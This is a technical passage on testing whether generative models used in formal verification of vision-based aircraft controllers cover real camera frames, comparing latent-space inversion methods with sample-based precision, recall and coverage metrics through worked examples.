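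According to Ducoffe and colleagues, the company Daedalean worked with the American and European aviation regulators, the FAA and EASA, on published reports about certifying vision-based landing. Daedalean did not disclose its networks or training images, so outsiders cannot check those images against a list of conditions.

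## Finding the nearest generated image to each real frame

Given a camera frame and the state at which the camera took it, the tester searches for the latent whose generated image is nearest to the frame. Researchers call this inversion because it works backwards from an image to a latent.

The distance from the frame to the image generated from any latent in the box is at least the projection distance, so any search that stays in the box gives an upper bound on the projection distance. If the bound is at most ε, the frame is covered, however crude the search was. If it is above ε, either no latent in the box gives an image within ε of the frame, or the search missed one that does. Proving that a frame is uncovered requires a lower bound, which descent and encoders, the methods below that need less computation, do not provide.

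### A generator with one latent

A toy generator with three pixels and one latent shows how a search goes wrong:

g(z) = (max(z, 0), max(−z, 0), 0.5), with z between −1 and 1

A positive latent brightens the first pixel and a negative one brightens the second, while the third stays mid-grey. This example omits the state for brevity. Let the real image be (0.7, 0.2, 0.5).

Among positive latents, z = 0.7 matches the first pixel and leaves an error of 0.2 in the second. Among negative latents, z = −0.2 matches the second pixel and leaves an error of 0.7 in the first. The projection distance is therefore 0.2, at z = 0.7.

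### Descent, restarts and encoders

Gradient descent starts from some latent, computes how the distance changes with the latent, takes a small step that reduces the distance, and repeats. Suppose it starts at z = −0.8 with a step size that halves the gap to the nearest low point each time. The latent moves to −0.5, −0.35, −0.275 and on towards −0.2, and the distance falls from 0.92 to 0.76 to 0.72 before levelling off at 0.7. To reach z = 0.7, the search would have to pass through z = 0, where the distance is 0.73, but it only takes steps that reduce the distance. With a tolerance of 0.5, the tester would record a covered image as uncovered, because the search stopped at a distance of 0.7.

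The usual remedy is to restart from several random latents and keep the best result. In the toy example, half of all starts lead to the right answer, so ten starts all fail about once in a thousand tries. With larger generators, the share of successful starts can be smaller. If it is only 1%, a hundred random starts all fail 37% of the time.

Lei, Jalal and colleagues (2019), in *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time*, tested descent on images whose latents they knew. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 20 latents, 60 hidden units and 784 output pixels. When they added noise to its output, descent almost never found the global minimum. On networks with random weights and no noise, descent always succeeded when there were few latents and always failed when there were 60 or more.

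Their alternative works backwards through the network one layer at a time, solving a linear program at each. It recovered the digit latents accurately most of the time. But its guarantee assumes random weights and layers that widen towards the output, whereas the taxi generator narrows from 256 units in its last hidden layer to 128 pixels. *When and How Can Deep Generative Models be Inverted?* (2020) builds on this idea and gives an algorithm with a provable guarantee for ReLU networks whose weights are not random. This algorithm also did better than descent in experiments.

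An encoder is a second network that takes an image and outputs a latent in a single pass. The tester can generate as much training data as needed by drawing latents and producing an image from each. In the toy example, the rule z = x₁ − x₂ (first pixel minus second) is a perfect encoder for generated images, but the real image lies outside the generative model's range. For that image, the rule gives z = 0.5, which generates an image 0.28 away from the real one.

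Starting descent from the encoder's output often works better than either method alone. Here, descent starts at the encoder's output of z = 0.5 and reaches z = 0.7, which gives the true distance. But if the encoder had output −0.1, descent would have ended at −0.2, so the combination still gives only an upper bound on the true distance.

### Why no fast method works for every generator

Lei and colleagues also proved that inversion is hard in general. Deciding whether any latent reproduces a given image exactly is NP-complete for ReLU networks with four layers, or with two if each entry of the latent must be −1 or 1. No method can be both fast and correct on all such networks unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe.

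The proof turns a logic puzzle into a generator. Each latent stands for a statement that is either true (1) or false (−1). A clause such as "a or b or not c" becomes a hidden unit:

max(0, −a − b + c − 2)

This unit equals 1 when a and b are false and c is true, the one case that breaks the clause, and 0 in the other seven cases. The output is the sum of these units over all the clauses, so it is 0 exactly when every clause holds. Finding a latent that generates 0 therefore solves the puzzle, and nobody knows a fast way to solve such puzzles in general. In the four-layer version, the extra layers force real-valued latents to be −1 or 1.

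A coverage test doesn't need an exact match. It asks whether some latent gives an image within ε, and Duman Keles and Hegde (2023), in *On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models*, studied this version. Assuming a stronger conjecture about logic puzzles, they found that the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of latents, and that this holds for Euclidean distance too. (For Euclidean distance they prove it for latents that are 0 or 1, and state the extension to real values without a proof.)

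The exponential growth in grid size matters little when there are only two latents, as in the taxi generator with its state held fixed. A grid with a spacing of 0.01 over the proof's latent square, from −0.8 to 0.8 each way, has 25,921 points. Trying them all for 10,000 frames is feasible, since it takes about 260 million runs of a small network. The grid also gives a lower bound on the minimum distance if the tester can prove that moving the latent by r changes the image by at most Kr. Every latent in the square is within 0.0071 of a grid point, so the true minimum is at most 0.0071K below the best grid value.

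The braking generator has four latents, so a grid with 161 values per latent has about 672 million points to check for each frame. For a large face generator with 512 latents, even two values per latent give 2^512 combinations, or about 10^154.

### Exact search with a verifier

The verifier that proves the controller safe can also measure projection distances. It is normally used for yes-or-no questions, such as whether any latent in the box gives an image within 0.3 of the frame. A tester could repeat the question at different distances to narrow down the minimum, but Strong, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* that these queries take a lot of computation and overlap. They instead build the minimisation into the verifier's search. The general technique is called branch and bound, and it works as follows on the toy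 generator.

1. Over the whole box, each of the first two pixels can take any value from 0 to 1. Considered separately, these intervals allow an exact match, so the lower bound on the distance is 0.
2. Split the box at z = 0. In the negative half the first pixel is always 0, so the distance is at least 0.7. In the positive half the second pixel is always 0, so the distance is at least 0.2.
3. Try one latent, say z = 0.5. Its distance is 0.28, which nothing in the negative half can beat, so discard that half.
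4. Split the positive half at 0.5. Between 0 and 0.5 the distance is at least 0.28. Between 0.5 and 1 it is at least 0.2, and the midpoint, z = 0.75, achieves 0.206. Discard the lower part.
5. The projection distance now lies between 0.2 and 0.206. Stop if that is precise enough, or keep splitting.

Descent has no counterpart to step 3. It can stop at −0.2 without having learned anything about the rest of the box.

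Some verifiers split the latent box, as here. Others, including Marabou, which Strong and colleagues extended, split on whether each hidden unit is on or off, because a ReLU network is linear once the state of every unit is fixed. Splitting the latent box suits generators with few latents. When Katz and colleagues bounded the steering angle for their taxi proof, they split the inputs until they knew the optimum to within 0.0001.

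An exact search may run out of time on a hard frame, but it still gives a lower and an upper bound on the distance to the nearest generated image. The frame is covered if the upper bound is at most ε, uncovered if the lower bound is above ε, and undecided otherwise. A tester who needs only one tolerance can save computation by running descent first, then running the verifier only on frames for which descent found no generated image within ε.

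### The recall of the taxi generators

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* applies this kind of solver to all 10,000 training images, holding the state at each image's recorded value, to get one distance per image. Recall at a given tolerance is the share of images whose distance is no larger than that tolerance. Katz and colleagues plot recall against tolerance and use the curve, rather than a single tolerance, to compare two candidates for the generator in the proof.

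Both candidates are plain ReLU networks, as the verifier requires, and both were trained using the same convolutional GAN. Katz and colleagues trained the adversarial candidate only to fool the GAN's discriminator, the network that distinguishes real images from generated ones. For the supervised candidate, they fed the same states and latents to the GAN's original generator and trained the small network to match the generator's output pixel by pixel, with a small reward for also fooling the discriminator.

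The adversarial candidate drew only the gaps between the centreline dashes, a case of mode collapse. The supervised candidate's distances were smaller and more tightly clustered, so it had the better recall curve, and Katz and colleagues used it in the proof. Because a solver had found the distances, they could attribute the adversarial candidate's larger distances to the generator. With descent alone, they could not have distinguished a dash that the search failed to match from one that the generator could not draw.

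They also looked at the worst-fitted image for each candidate. For the supervised candidate, this was in a frame from near the edge of the state space, and the line along the runway's edge was at a slightly wrong angle. For the adversarial candidate, large sections of a dash were missing. Distance alone cannot distinguish these two errors, although the second may matter much more for a controller that steers by the centreline.

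In most of the images, the error was spread over the whole frame. But a tolerance of 1, the distance for one pixel turned from black to white, also allows four pixels to each be wrong by half the scale. In an 8-by-16 image, those four pixels could be most of a dash.

After their first attempt at verification, Katz and colleagues shrank the latent box from ±1 to ±0.8 because latents near its edge often produced images with artefacts. Removing latents can increase a projection distance but never reduce it, so they checked recall again on the same training images and found no significant loss. This check would not reveal a loss among real images that differ from the training images and need the outer latents.

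### Errors at one fixed latent

Akinwande and colleagues compared more generators, but did not search for the nearest image. For each test frame, they generated one image at the recorded state and measured the difference. According to their appendix on fidelity, they set the latents to the centre of their range for every GAN and for all but one of the new generators, which they call world models. The exception was the world model for colour braking images, which received the sun height at which the simulator had rendered each frame.

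The distance column below is the root mean square error (RMSE) multiplied by the square root of the number of pixel values in an image. Taxiing images have 128 pixel values, grey braking images have 1,024 and colour braking images have 3,072.

| Images | Generator | Parameters | Latent | RMSE | As a distance | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Original GAN, retrained | 2.76 million | Centre | 0.0414 | 0.47 | 0.855 |
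| Taxiing | Smaller generator from the proof | 232,000 | Centre | 0.0407 | 0.46 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | World model | 50,000 | Centre | 0.0368 | 0.42 | 0.867 |
| Taxiing | World model | 136,000 | Centre | 0.0330 | 0.37 | 0.898 |
| Taxiing | World model | 231,000 | Centre | 0.0320 | 0.36 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | GAN from the benchmark | 430,000 | Centre | 0.1862 | 6.0 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey | World model | 30,000 | Centre | 0.1667 | 5.3 | 0.713 |
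| Braking, colour | GAN from the benchmark | 3.86 million | Centre | 0.1908 | 10.6 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | Frame's sun height | 0.1181 | 6.5 | 0.823 |

The centre of the range lies inside the latent box of the proof, so each frame's error is a valid upper bound on its projection distance. For the generator in the taxi proof, the average projection distance over the 1,002 test frames is therefore at most about 0.46. The table also implies a rough minimum for recall. If the RMSE pools the squared errors of all frames, the mean squared distance is 0.21, so at most 21% of the frames can be more than 1 away from the range. At a tolerance of 1, recall on these frames is then at least 79%, and a search over latents could only raise it. (That generator descends from a GAN trained on the same frames, so new ones might fare worse.)

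The table is less useful for ranking generators by coverage. Suppose half of all frames show a dash, drawn as one white pixel on black, and the rest are all black. Generator A always draws the pixel mid-grey, whatever the latent. Generator B draws it white for some latents, including the central one, and black for the rest. At the central latent, A is off by 0.5 on every frame, while B is exact on half of them and off by 1 on the others, so A has the lower RMSE (0.5 against 0.71). Yet only B can reproduce every frame exactly; A can't reproduce any. The taxi latents mainly control how much of a dash is in view, so a comparison at the central latent may penalise the GANs for varying the dash, even though coverage requires that variation.

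The comparison on the colour braking images also favours the world model because that model received the correct sun height for each frame as well as the recorded state, while the GAN received only the state. Searching over the GAN's latents might narrow the gap.

For the grey braking GAN, a search would probably help very little, because the proof allows its latents to vary by only ±0.01. If so, its projection distances are close to 6, though differences in scenery may account for some of that distance. A tolerance of 6 would allow 36 pixels to flip from black to white, and the verifier would have to show that the car still brakes in time whichever 36 flipped.

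### Searches that flatter a generator

A poor search makes coverage look worse than it is, but the tester can fix this with more computing time. A mistake that makes coverage look better than it is is more dangerous, because it gives a distance below the projection distance and lets an uncovered frame pass.

In the simplest case, a frame passes wrongly because the search leaves the latent box. Suppose the proof for the toy generator covers only latents from −0.5 to 0.5. The nearest permitted image is then at z = 0.5, at a distance of 0.28, but an unrestricted search still returns a distance of 0.2. With a tolerance of 0.25, the frame passes when it should fail. In the braking benchmark, a search over the latents that are common in training, from about −2 to 2, would cover 200 times the permitted width in each of four directions, or 1.6 billion times the volume.

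Projected gradient descent avoids this by moving the latent back to the nearest point of the box after every step. An encoder's output needs the same correction before the distance is measured. Letting the search adjust the state also makes the model look better than it is, as with the taxiing aircraft's turned camera.

A search can also use inputs that the generator never receives in normal operation. StyleGAN, a face generator from 2018, normally turns its random input into one list of 512 numbers and feeds that list to all 18 of its layers. *Image2StyleGAN* (2019) searched for a separate list for each layer, 9,216 numbers in all. Reconstructions became much better, and a network trained only on human faces could now reproduce cats, cars and paintings. This was progress for editing photographs, but it would have been worthless as a test of coverage, since a model trained on faces does not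 generate cars when it runs normally.

Diffusion models are even more flexible. They generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps, and the starting noise often has as many values as the image. If the steps add no randomness, a program can run them backwards from a real image to a noise pattern, then forwards to reconstruct the image. A close reconstruction is then weak evidence that the model learned to produce images of that kind.

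Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, give recent evidence from a related procedure, in which they add noise to an image and let the model remove it. They found that the model can restore images unlike its training data as accurately as familiar ones, or more accurately. They tested twelve pairs of image collections and recorded how often a random unfamiliar image scored worse than a random familiar one. For an existing detector based on reconstruction error, this happened 99.6% of the time when a model trained on photographs of house numbers was given faces, but only 49.6% of the time, about chance, when the model had been trained on small photographs of objects (the CIFAR-100 collection).

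The paper explains the reversal with a simple geometric case. The training images lie on two parallel sheets, and the foreign images lie halfway between them. Heavy noise hides which sheet an image came from, so the model's best estimate is the average of the two, where the foreign images lie. The same example shows why this error does not bound a projection distance. The estimate is an average of possible images and may not be an image the model would ever generate.

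Inversion is scored by how faithfully it reconstructs each image. According to *Compression Asymmetry and Trajectory Binding in Noise-Anchored Diffusion Inversion* (2026), a better score can accompany a worse match between the reconstructions and the real images as distributions. *Instability in Diffusion ODEs* (2025) traces occasional large errors in diffusion inversion to numerical instability, and found that reconstruction error in the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 rose with a measure of that instability. A large error therefore doesn't prove that the model cannot generate the image, since numerical instability may have caused it.

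If a diffusion model can produce every camera frame from some noise pattern, its recall over all noise patterns is correctly measured as high. But a proof would then have to cover all those patterns, and so nearly the same images as a useless generator that produces every possible image. If the proof covers only a small box of noise patterns, the search for the nearest generated image must stay in that box too.

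### Two controls

A tester can detect most of these problems by running the same search on images for which the right answer is at least roughly known.

The first control runs the search on the generator's own images. Each image is generated at some state from a latent drawn from the box, and the search receives the image and the state but not the latent. *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026), which uses reconstruction errors for detection, states that a generated image is its own nearest point in the range, so any remaining error comes from the procedure. In the toy example, descent from a single random start fails this control about half the time, because it gets stuck near zero whenever the start and the true latent have opposite signs. If the typical distance for generated images is 0.3, a distance of 0.35 for a real frame is little evidence about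 the generator.

Subtracting one figure from the other doesn't give the true distance, however, because a search may work better on generated images than on real ones. The toy encoder passes this control perfectly but still returns 0.28 instead of 0.2 for the real image. A harder version of the control adds a disturbance of known size to each generated image. If the disturbance has length 0.2, the projection distance is at most 0.2, so any larger result means the search failed. The toy's real image is the image generated at z = 0.7 with 0.2 added to its second pixel, so this version detects the encoder's error.

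The other control uses images that the generator should not be able to produce. For a taxi generator, these might be photographs of corridors, shrunk to 8 by 16 grey pixels and adjusted to the same average brightness as the runway frames. Their distances to the nearest generated image should be well above ε. If many fall within ε, the tolerance is too loose or the search has more freedom than the proof allows, and high recall on runway frames is weak evidence of coverage. Runway frames with wrong state labels make a stricter test. If a frame taken five metres left of the centreline passes when labelled as five metres right, the measurement cannot detect an error that could steer the aircraft off the runway.

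A plain grey frame is worth including because featureless images lie fairly close to everything. Katz and colleagues shifted every taxi image to an average brightness of 0.5. If the pixels in a generated runway image have a standard deviation of 0.08 around that average, a uniform grey frame is only about 0.9 away from it. At a tolerance of 1, the grey frame would count as covered, and the verifier would have to prove that the aircraft stays on the runway even when the camera image is plain grey.

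## Estimating precision and recall from samples

Finding the nearest generated image takes a separate search for every camera frame. Researchers who build image generators usually avoid these searches by collecting a set of real images and a set of generated images, then computing scores from how much the two sets overlap. They also call these scores precision and recall, but Katz and colleagues measured recall differently, using a solver to compute pixel distances while holding the state fixed.

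Most papers on image generators also report a single number, the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A pretrained vision network turns each image into a list of numbers, its features. With μ for the mean of the features, Σ for their covariance, and r and g for real and generated,

FID = ‖μr − μg‖² + trace(Σr + Σg − 2(Σr Σg)^½)

A generator can get a low (good) FID despite poor coverage if the real images vary little. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that BigGAN, trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet, had quite a good FID for lemons and broccoli although it missed much of their variation. Frames of one runway from one camera also vary little, so a taxi generator could have the same problem.

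### Recall as a point on a curve

*Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* replaces the single number with a curve. Let P be the distribution of real images and Q that of generated ones. Q has precision α at recall β if there are distributions μ, ν_P and ν_Q with

P = βμ + (1 − β)ν_P

Q = αμ + (1 − α)ν_Q

Here μ is a part that the two distributions share, ν_P is what the generator misses, and ν_Q is what it adds. Different choices of μ give different pairs of α and β, and the best pairs form the curve. If there are finitely many kinds of image ω, each λ > 0 gives one point on it:

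α(λ) = Σ min(λP(ω), Q(ω))

β(λ) = Σ min(P(ω), Q(ω)/λ)

Suppose half of all real taxi frames show a centreline dash, but only a tenth of the generated ones do. At λ = 1, precision and recall are both 0.6. At λ = 0.2, precision is 0.2 and recall is 1. At λ = 1.8, precision is 1 and recall is 0.56.

The point with the highest recall is the one that matters for a safety proof. Its recall is the share of real images whose kind the generator can produce at all, which is 100% in this example. The verifier examines every latent in the box, so it checks the frames with a dash even if random latents rarely produce them.

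Real photographs almost never repeat exactly, so the method needs a way to sort them into kinds. Sajjadi and colleagues run both sets through the Inception network, a classifier of photographs, and group all the features into 20 clusters. Each cluster then serves as one kind of image. Because the clustering is random, they average the curves from several runs. To compare many models, they reduce each curve to two numbers, the largest values of F₈ and F₁⸝₈ along it, where

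F_b = (1 + b²) · precision · recall / (b² · precision + recall)

F₈ gives more weight to recall and F₁⸝₈ to precision. In one test, the real set held small photographs from five classes, and the "generated" sets held real photographs from one to ten classes. The sets with four and six classes had similar FIDs, but their curves differed clearly. The set missing a class lost recall, and the set with an extra class lost precision.

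Twenty clusters is a coarse division of camera images. If frames with and without a hangar's shadow fall into the same cluster, a generator that never draws the shadow loses no recall. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found the method unreliable in other ways. They compared four setups of the face generator StyleGAN, and one had a nearly perfect precision-recall curve even though almost all its images were visibly broken. The setup with very good but similar faces got the lowest precision. They suspect that such a generator's images are packed so tightly in feature space that some clusters contain no real images.

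Later work estimates the curve with classifiers instead of clusters. *Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation* extends the definition to arbitrary distributions and trains a classifier to separate real images from generated ones. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (Sykes, Simon and colleagues, 2025) derives an upper bound on the estimation risk and shows that several well-known single scores correspond to the ends of the curve.

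### Balls around each sample

The score that most papers now call recall comes from Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, who estimate the two ends directly. Around every point in a set, they draw a ball that reaches to the point's kth nearest neighbour in the same set. Together, the balls approximate the region that the set came from. Write R_k(x) for the radius of the ball around x. Then

recall = share of real points x with ‖x − y‖ ≤ R_k(y) for at least one generated point y

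precision = share of generated points y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ R_k(x) for at least one real point x

All distances are between the images' feature vectors. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues take 4,096 features per image from VGG-16, another classifier of photographs, and use k = 3 with 50,000 images in each set. A larger k enlarges every ball, which raises both scores. With a small k, the balls leave gaps between samples, so some images that belong to the region are counted as outside it.

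Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, kept the balls but objected to drawing them around generated points, because generators often produce a few images unlike any others. They proposed two scores that use only balls around real points. For M generated points,

density = (1/kM) × (sum over generated points of the number of real balls that contain each)

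coverage score = share of real points whose ball contains at least one generated point

Density takes the place of precision and can exceed 1. The coverage score takes the place of recall.

Naeem and colleagues also worked out the coverage score to expect from a perfect generator. A real point is uncovered only if its k nearest neighbours, among all the other real and generated points, are all real. If both sets are large, equal in size and from the same distribution, each neighbour is real about half the time, so the expected score is about 1 − 1/2^k. For k = 5, which they recommend with 10,000 images in each set, this is 0.969. Recall has no such formula. When they drew both sets from the same 64-dimensional Gaussian distribution, the coverage score was 0.97 but recall was only 0.67.

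### A worked example with k = 1

Suppose each image has a single feature. The real images have values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the last might be the only night image in the set. The generated images have values 0.4, 1.4 and 2.4.

Each generated point is 1 away from its nearest generated neighbour, so the three balls together span −0.6 to 3.4. They contain four of the five real points, so recall is 0.8. For the coverage score, the balls around the real points 0 to 3 have radius 1, and each contains a generated point. The nearest real neighbour of 10 is 3, so the ball around 10 spans 3 to 17 and contains no generated point. The coverage score is therefore also 0.8.

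Adding a stray generated point at 20 raises recall to 1.0, even though the generated point nearest to the real point 10 is still 7.6 away. The stray point's nearest generated neighbour is 17.6 away, so its ball spans 2.4 to 37.6 and contains 10. The coverage score doesn't change because 20 lies outside every real ball.

Naeem's score fails when a different generated point is added. A point at 3.5 falls just inside the ball around the isolated real point at 10, so that real point counts as covered even though the generated point is 6.5 away. Each real point between 0 and 3 counts as covered only if a generated point is within 1 of it. The test is therefore loosest where real data are sparse, as they would be for rare conditions in a collection of camera frames.

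| Generated points | Distance from 10 to the nearest | Recall | Coverage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 1.4, 2.4 | 7.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| the same and 20 | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| the same three and 3.5 | 6.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| the same three, 3.5 and 20 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The choice of k matters just as much. With k = 2, the ball around 10 extends to the real point at 2, so it contains the generated point at 2.4. This raises the coverage score of the original three points to 1.0 without any addition.

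Adding the stray point at 20 lowers precision from 1.0 to 0.75, which is some warning of the problem. In a set of 50,000 images, one stray image changes precision by only 0.002 percentage points, but its ball may still contain many real images. Density is misleading even without the stray point. Each of the original three points lies in the balls around two real points, so density is 2, twice what a perfect generator should get.

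*Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) gives an extreme example of this fault, a "generator" that outputs only the two training images farthest apart. In the example, these are 0 and 10. With k = 1, each has a ball of radius 10 that contains every real point, so precision and recall are both 1.0. This works only because the sample contains just two images. If it contained 50,000 copies of the same two, the balls would have radius zero and recall would be close to zero.

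### How the measures do in tests

Stray images also inflate recall for real generators. Naeem and colleagues ranked StyleGAN's images of faces and bedrooms by how isolated they were, and set aside the most isolated ones, many of them distorted. When they added these back, recall rose by more than 11% for faces and 15% for bedrooms, while coverage rose by less than 2%.

In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) collected the known ways such measures fail and turned each into a test on artificial data, with pass criteria that a program checks. They tested six pairs of measures. Their results list 30 criteria for each recall measure, a few of which apply only to tabular data. Kynkäänniemi's recall met 9 of the 30. Naeem's coverage score met 13, and no recall measure met more. Räisä and colleagues conclude that none of the measures can show whether a generator is good in absolute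 terms, which someone relying on a proof needs to know.

In one test, the real and generated data matched in many dimensions but did not overlap at all in one other. Every measure of recall failed the main criterion. A large difference in one dimension adds little to a Euclidean distance that also includes ordinary variation in many others. The measures could miss a shadow or a displaced line in a camera image in the same way if it affects only a few features.

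In another test, the real and generated data filled two high-dimensional cubes that shared 20% of their volume. The scores should have been near 0.2, but none were. They also kept changing as both samples grew past 1,000 points, and many still depended on sample size at around 10,000. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had tested one image generator and reported that the number of samples only weakly affected their scores, but a tester with a few hundred camera frames can't rely on that claim. *M3-Score* (2026), which studies generated medical images, also notes that balls give a reliable estimate only when the samples are dense.

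### Why many dimensions upset the balls

Räisä and colleagues also tested for a fault that Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed had reported in 2023. In this test, the real points lie on the surface of one sphere and the generated points on the surface of another with the same centre but a different radius. The surfaces don't overlap, so recall should be zero. In many dimensions, most measures give a low score either when the generated sphere is inside the real one or when it is outside, but not both.

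This is because two random directions in a very high-dimensional space are almost always close to a right angle. Two random points on a sphere of radius r are therefore about r√2 apart, and random points on concentric spheres of radius r and R are about √(r² + R²) apart.

If the real sphere has radius 1 and the generated sphere has radius 1.1, generated points are about 1.56 from their nearest generated neighbours but only about 1.49 from the real points. Every real point therefore lies inside a generated ball, and recall is 1. If the generated sphere has radius 0.9 instead, the generated balls have radius 1.27 and the real points are 1.35 away, so no real point lies inside one and recall is 0.

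Recall is therefore higher for a generator that slightly exaggerates the real variation than for one that slightly understates it. The coverage score does the reverse because it uses balls around the real samples, with a radius of 1.41. It is 0 for the larger generated sphere and 1 for the smaller.

Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed proposed taking the smaller of recall and the coverage score, which gives 0 in both cases. This was the only measure of recall to pass the sphere test, although it failed many other tests. It also corrects the two middle rows of the table above, where only one score is wrong, but not the last row, where the stray points at 3.5 and 20 make both wrong.

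### Newer scores, and whether rarity should count

Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, try to make the absolute value meaningful. They show how density can mislead using RESFLOW, a generator trained on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 collection. RESFLOW had a density of 2.47, although 48,373 of the 50,000 real balls contained no generated image. Four balls contained more than 10,000 generated images each. These were centred on odd photographs, including a toy ship on a stand and a horse that seemed to have two legs. When they limited each ball's radius to the median radius and each generated image's contribution to 1, RESFLOW's density fell to 0.00.

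Their version of the coverage score counts how many generated points each real ball contains, up to k:

clipped coverage, before calibration = average over real points of min(number of generated points in the ball / k, 1)

In the worked example with k = 2, the ball around 10 contains one generated point out of a possible two, so it adds 0.5 instead of 1, and the uncalibrated score is 0.9. The radii still have no upper limit, so the test is still loosest for isolated real images.

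Salvy and colleagues then calculate how this average should fall as junk images that lie outside every real ball replace part of a perfect generated set. They rescale the score so that it falls linearly with the share of junk. A clipped coverage of 0.4 means that the set covers the real data as well as a mixture of 40% good images and 60% junk would. Clipped coverage was the only recall-type score they tested that fell linearly when they mixed images of pure noise into CIFAR-10 photographs.

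*CADMA* (2026) adds the restriction that each generated image can cover only one real image. It takes equal numbers of real and generated images and pairs as many real images as possible, each with a different generated image inside its ball. The score is the fraction of real images that are paired. It also caps each ball's radius at the average radius. In the last row of the table, the average radius is 2.2, so the ball around 10 spans only 7.8 to 12.2 and contains no generated points. The other four real points are paired, so the score is 0.8, while recall and Naeem's coverage score are both 1.0.

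To test CADMA's score, the researchers split CIFAR-10 photographs into two equal sets and treated one as generated. In that set, they gradually replaced images from nine classes with images from the tenth, assuming that the correct score would fall in a straight line from 1 to 0.1. They repeated the test with artificial data and with images from foreign classes. On average, CADMA's score was off by 0.027, clipped coverage by 0.035, Naeem's coverage score by 0.209 and recall by 0.213. The researchers were evaluating their own score, and the test favours the kind of score they designed.

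It also assumes that a generator covers a class less well when it produces that class less often, which does not suit a proof. Midway through the replacement, all ten classes are still present, but nine have become rarer. CADMA treats a high score at that stage as too optimistic. But if a generator produces night frames for one latent in a thousand, the verifier still has to show that the controller handles them. Salvy's calibration has the same problem. A generator that produces real images 40% of the time and noise the rest would score about 0.4, even if its range contains every real image. The noise would make the proof harder, but the proof would still cover every real frame.

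Naeem and colleagues criticize recall for responding slowly when classes become rare. They gradually reduced nine of ten clusters of artificial data, and recall barely changed until the remaining cluster made up 90% of the generated set. This is less of a fault when measuring whether a model covers real images, because all ten clusters were still present until the end. To prove that a model covers them, the tester would want a score that ignores how often an image appears and isn't distorted by stray points. None of these scores does both.

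### What the feature network keeps and loses

All these scores depend on which network supplies the features. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues got similar results from VGG-16 and Inception on faces. They also tried features from VGG-16's earlier layers, which keep more information about where things are in the picture, but these worked considerably worse. They attribute this to sparse samples seldom containing two images with nearly the same spatial layout.

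Ignoring layout is convenient when rating portraits, but the controller of a taxiing aircraft relies mostly on layout. Shifting the centreline a few pixels to one side changes the steering angle, yet a network that puts little weight on position may give nearly the same features for the original and shifted images.

The networks were also trained on photographs, and can do badly on other kinds of images. Naeem and colleagues scored a generator of spoken digits by turning the sounds into images of their frequencies over time. The generated sounds covered a variety of digits, but recall was 0.029 with features from a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, and 0.572 when the VGG-16 had random weights. They recommend random weights when the images look very different from ImageNet photographs. A grey runway frame of 8 by 16 pixels is probably different enough, and the tester would have to enlarge it before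 either network could process it.

More recent work often uses DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled images. Salvy and colleagues and the CADMA researchers both chose it based on a 2023 study by Stein and colleagues, which compared generator scores with human judgement of whether images look real. That judgement doesn't test whether an aircraft would steer correctly using the images. Salvy and colleagues call the choice of network an open question.

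Even with the network fixed, different measures give very different scores. Salvy and colleagues compared 50,000 faces from a diffusion model with 50,000 real ones, using DINOv2 features. On these same images, recall was 0.40 and coverage was 0.58. A variant that requires several generated images in each ball gave 0.46, and one that replaces the sharp edge of the balls with probabilities gave 0.69.

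### What a high recall leaves open for a proof

If a taxi generator has a recall of 0.95 on 10,000 test frames, the projection distances of those frames could still be large, because a frame counts if it falls inside any ball, and the balls differ in size. In the worked example, the real point 10 counted at a distance of 7.6, while its neighbours had generated points within 0.6. A verifier needs one tolerance ε for the margin around the generated images, and knowing which frames fall inside balls of different sizes doesn't provide one. The largest radius wouldn't help much, because it is a distance between features and doesn't limit the difference in pixels.

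The scores also pool all states, so a real frame taken on the centreline can count as covered because it resembles a frame generated for a position at the runway's edge. If the camera were knocked 5 degrees out of line, as in the earlier example, about 55/60 of the real frames would still resemble some generated frame, because the taxi data cover 60 degrees of heading. Recall would be about 0.92 even with a perfect generator and no oversized balls, although the proof would no longer apply to the aircraft.

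An engineer could compute recall separately in each part of the state space, but there are rarely enough images. Even a 10-by-10 grid would leave only about 100 of the taxi frames in each cell, and each cell would still span more than 2 metres and 6 degrees. Each recall estimate would therefore still pool images from different states, causing the same error on a smaller scale.

To generate images, papers on image generators usually sample latents from the distribution used in training. The braking benchmark's verifier examined only images from a tiny latent box, so recall estimated this way would describe a much more varied set of images.

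The score can also be too high or too low. Oversized balls and pooled states raise it, while the finite sample lowers it, because the nearest image the model can generate may not be in the sample. By contrast, even a random search for the nearest image gives a valid upper bound on the projection distance, provided it stays within the latent box and uses the recorded state. This search needs neither balls nor a feature network.

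### Comparing two generators

The scores are more useful for choosing which of two generators to develop further, because errors that affect both generators alike may largely cancel in the comparison. They also need no search over latents, so they work for generators that are hard to invert, such as diffusion models.

Scores can be compared fairly only if everything else stays the same, which is seldom true of published scores. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) uses Inception features with k = 5, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used VGG-16 with k = 3, and CADMA uses DINOv2 with k = 70. *ROMS-IMLE* (2026) compares image generators using Kynkäänniemi's scores, but some earlier papers reported no precision or recall, so its researchers computed the missing figures themselves.

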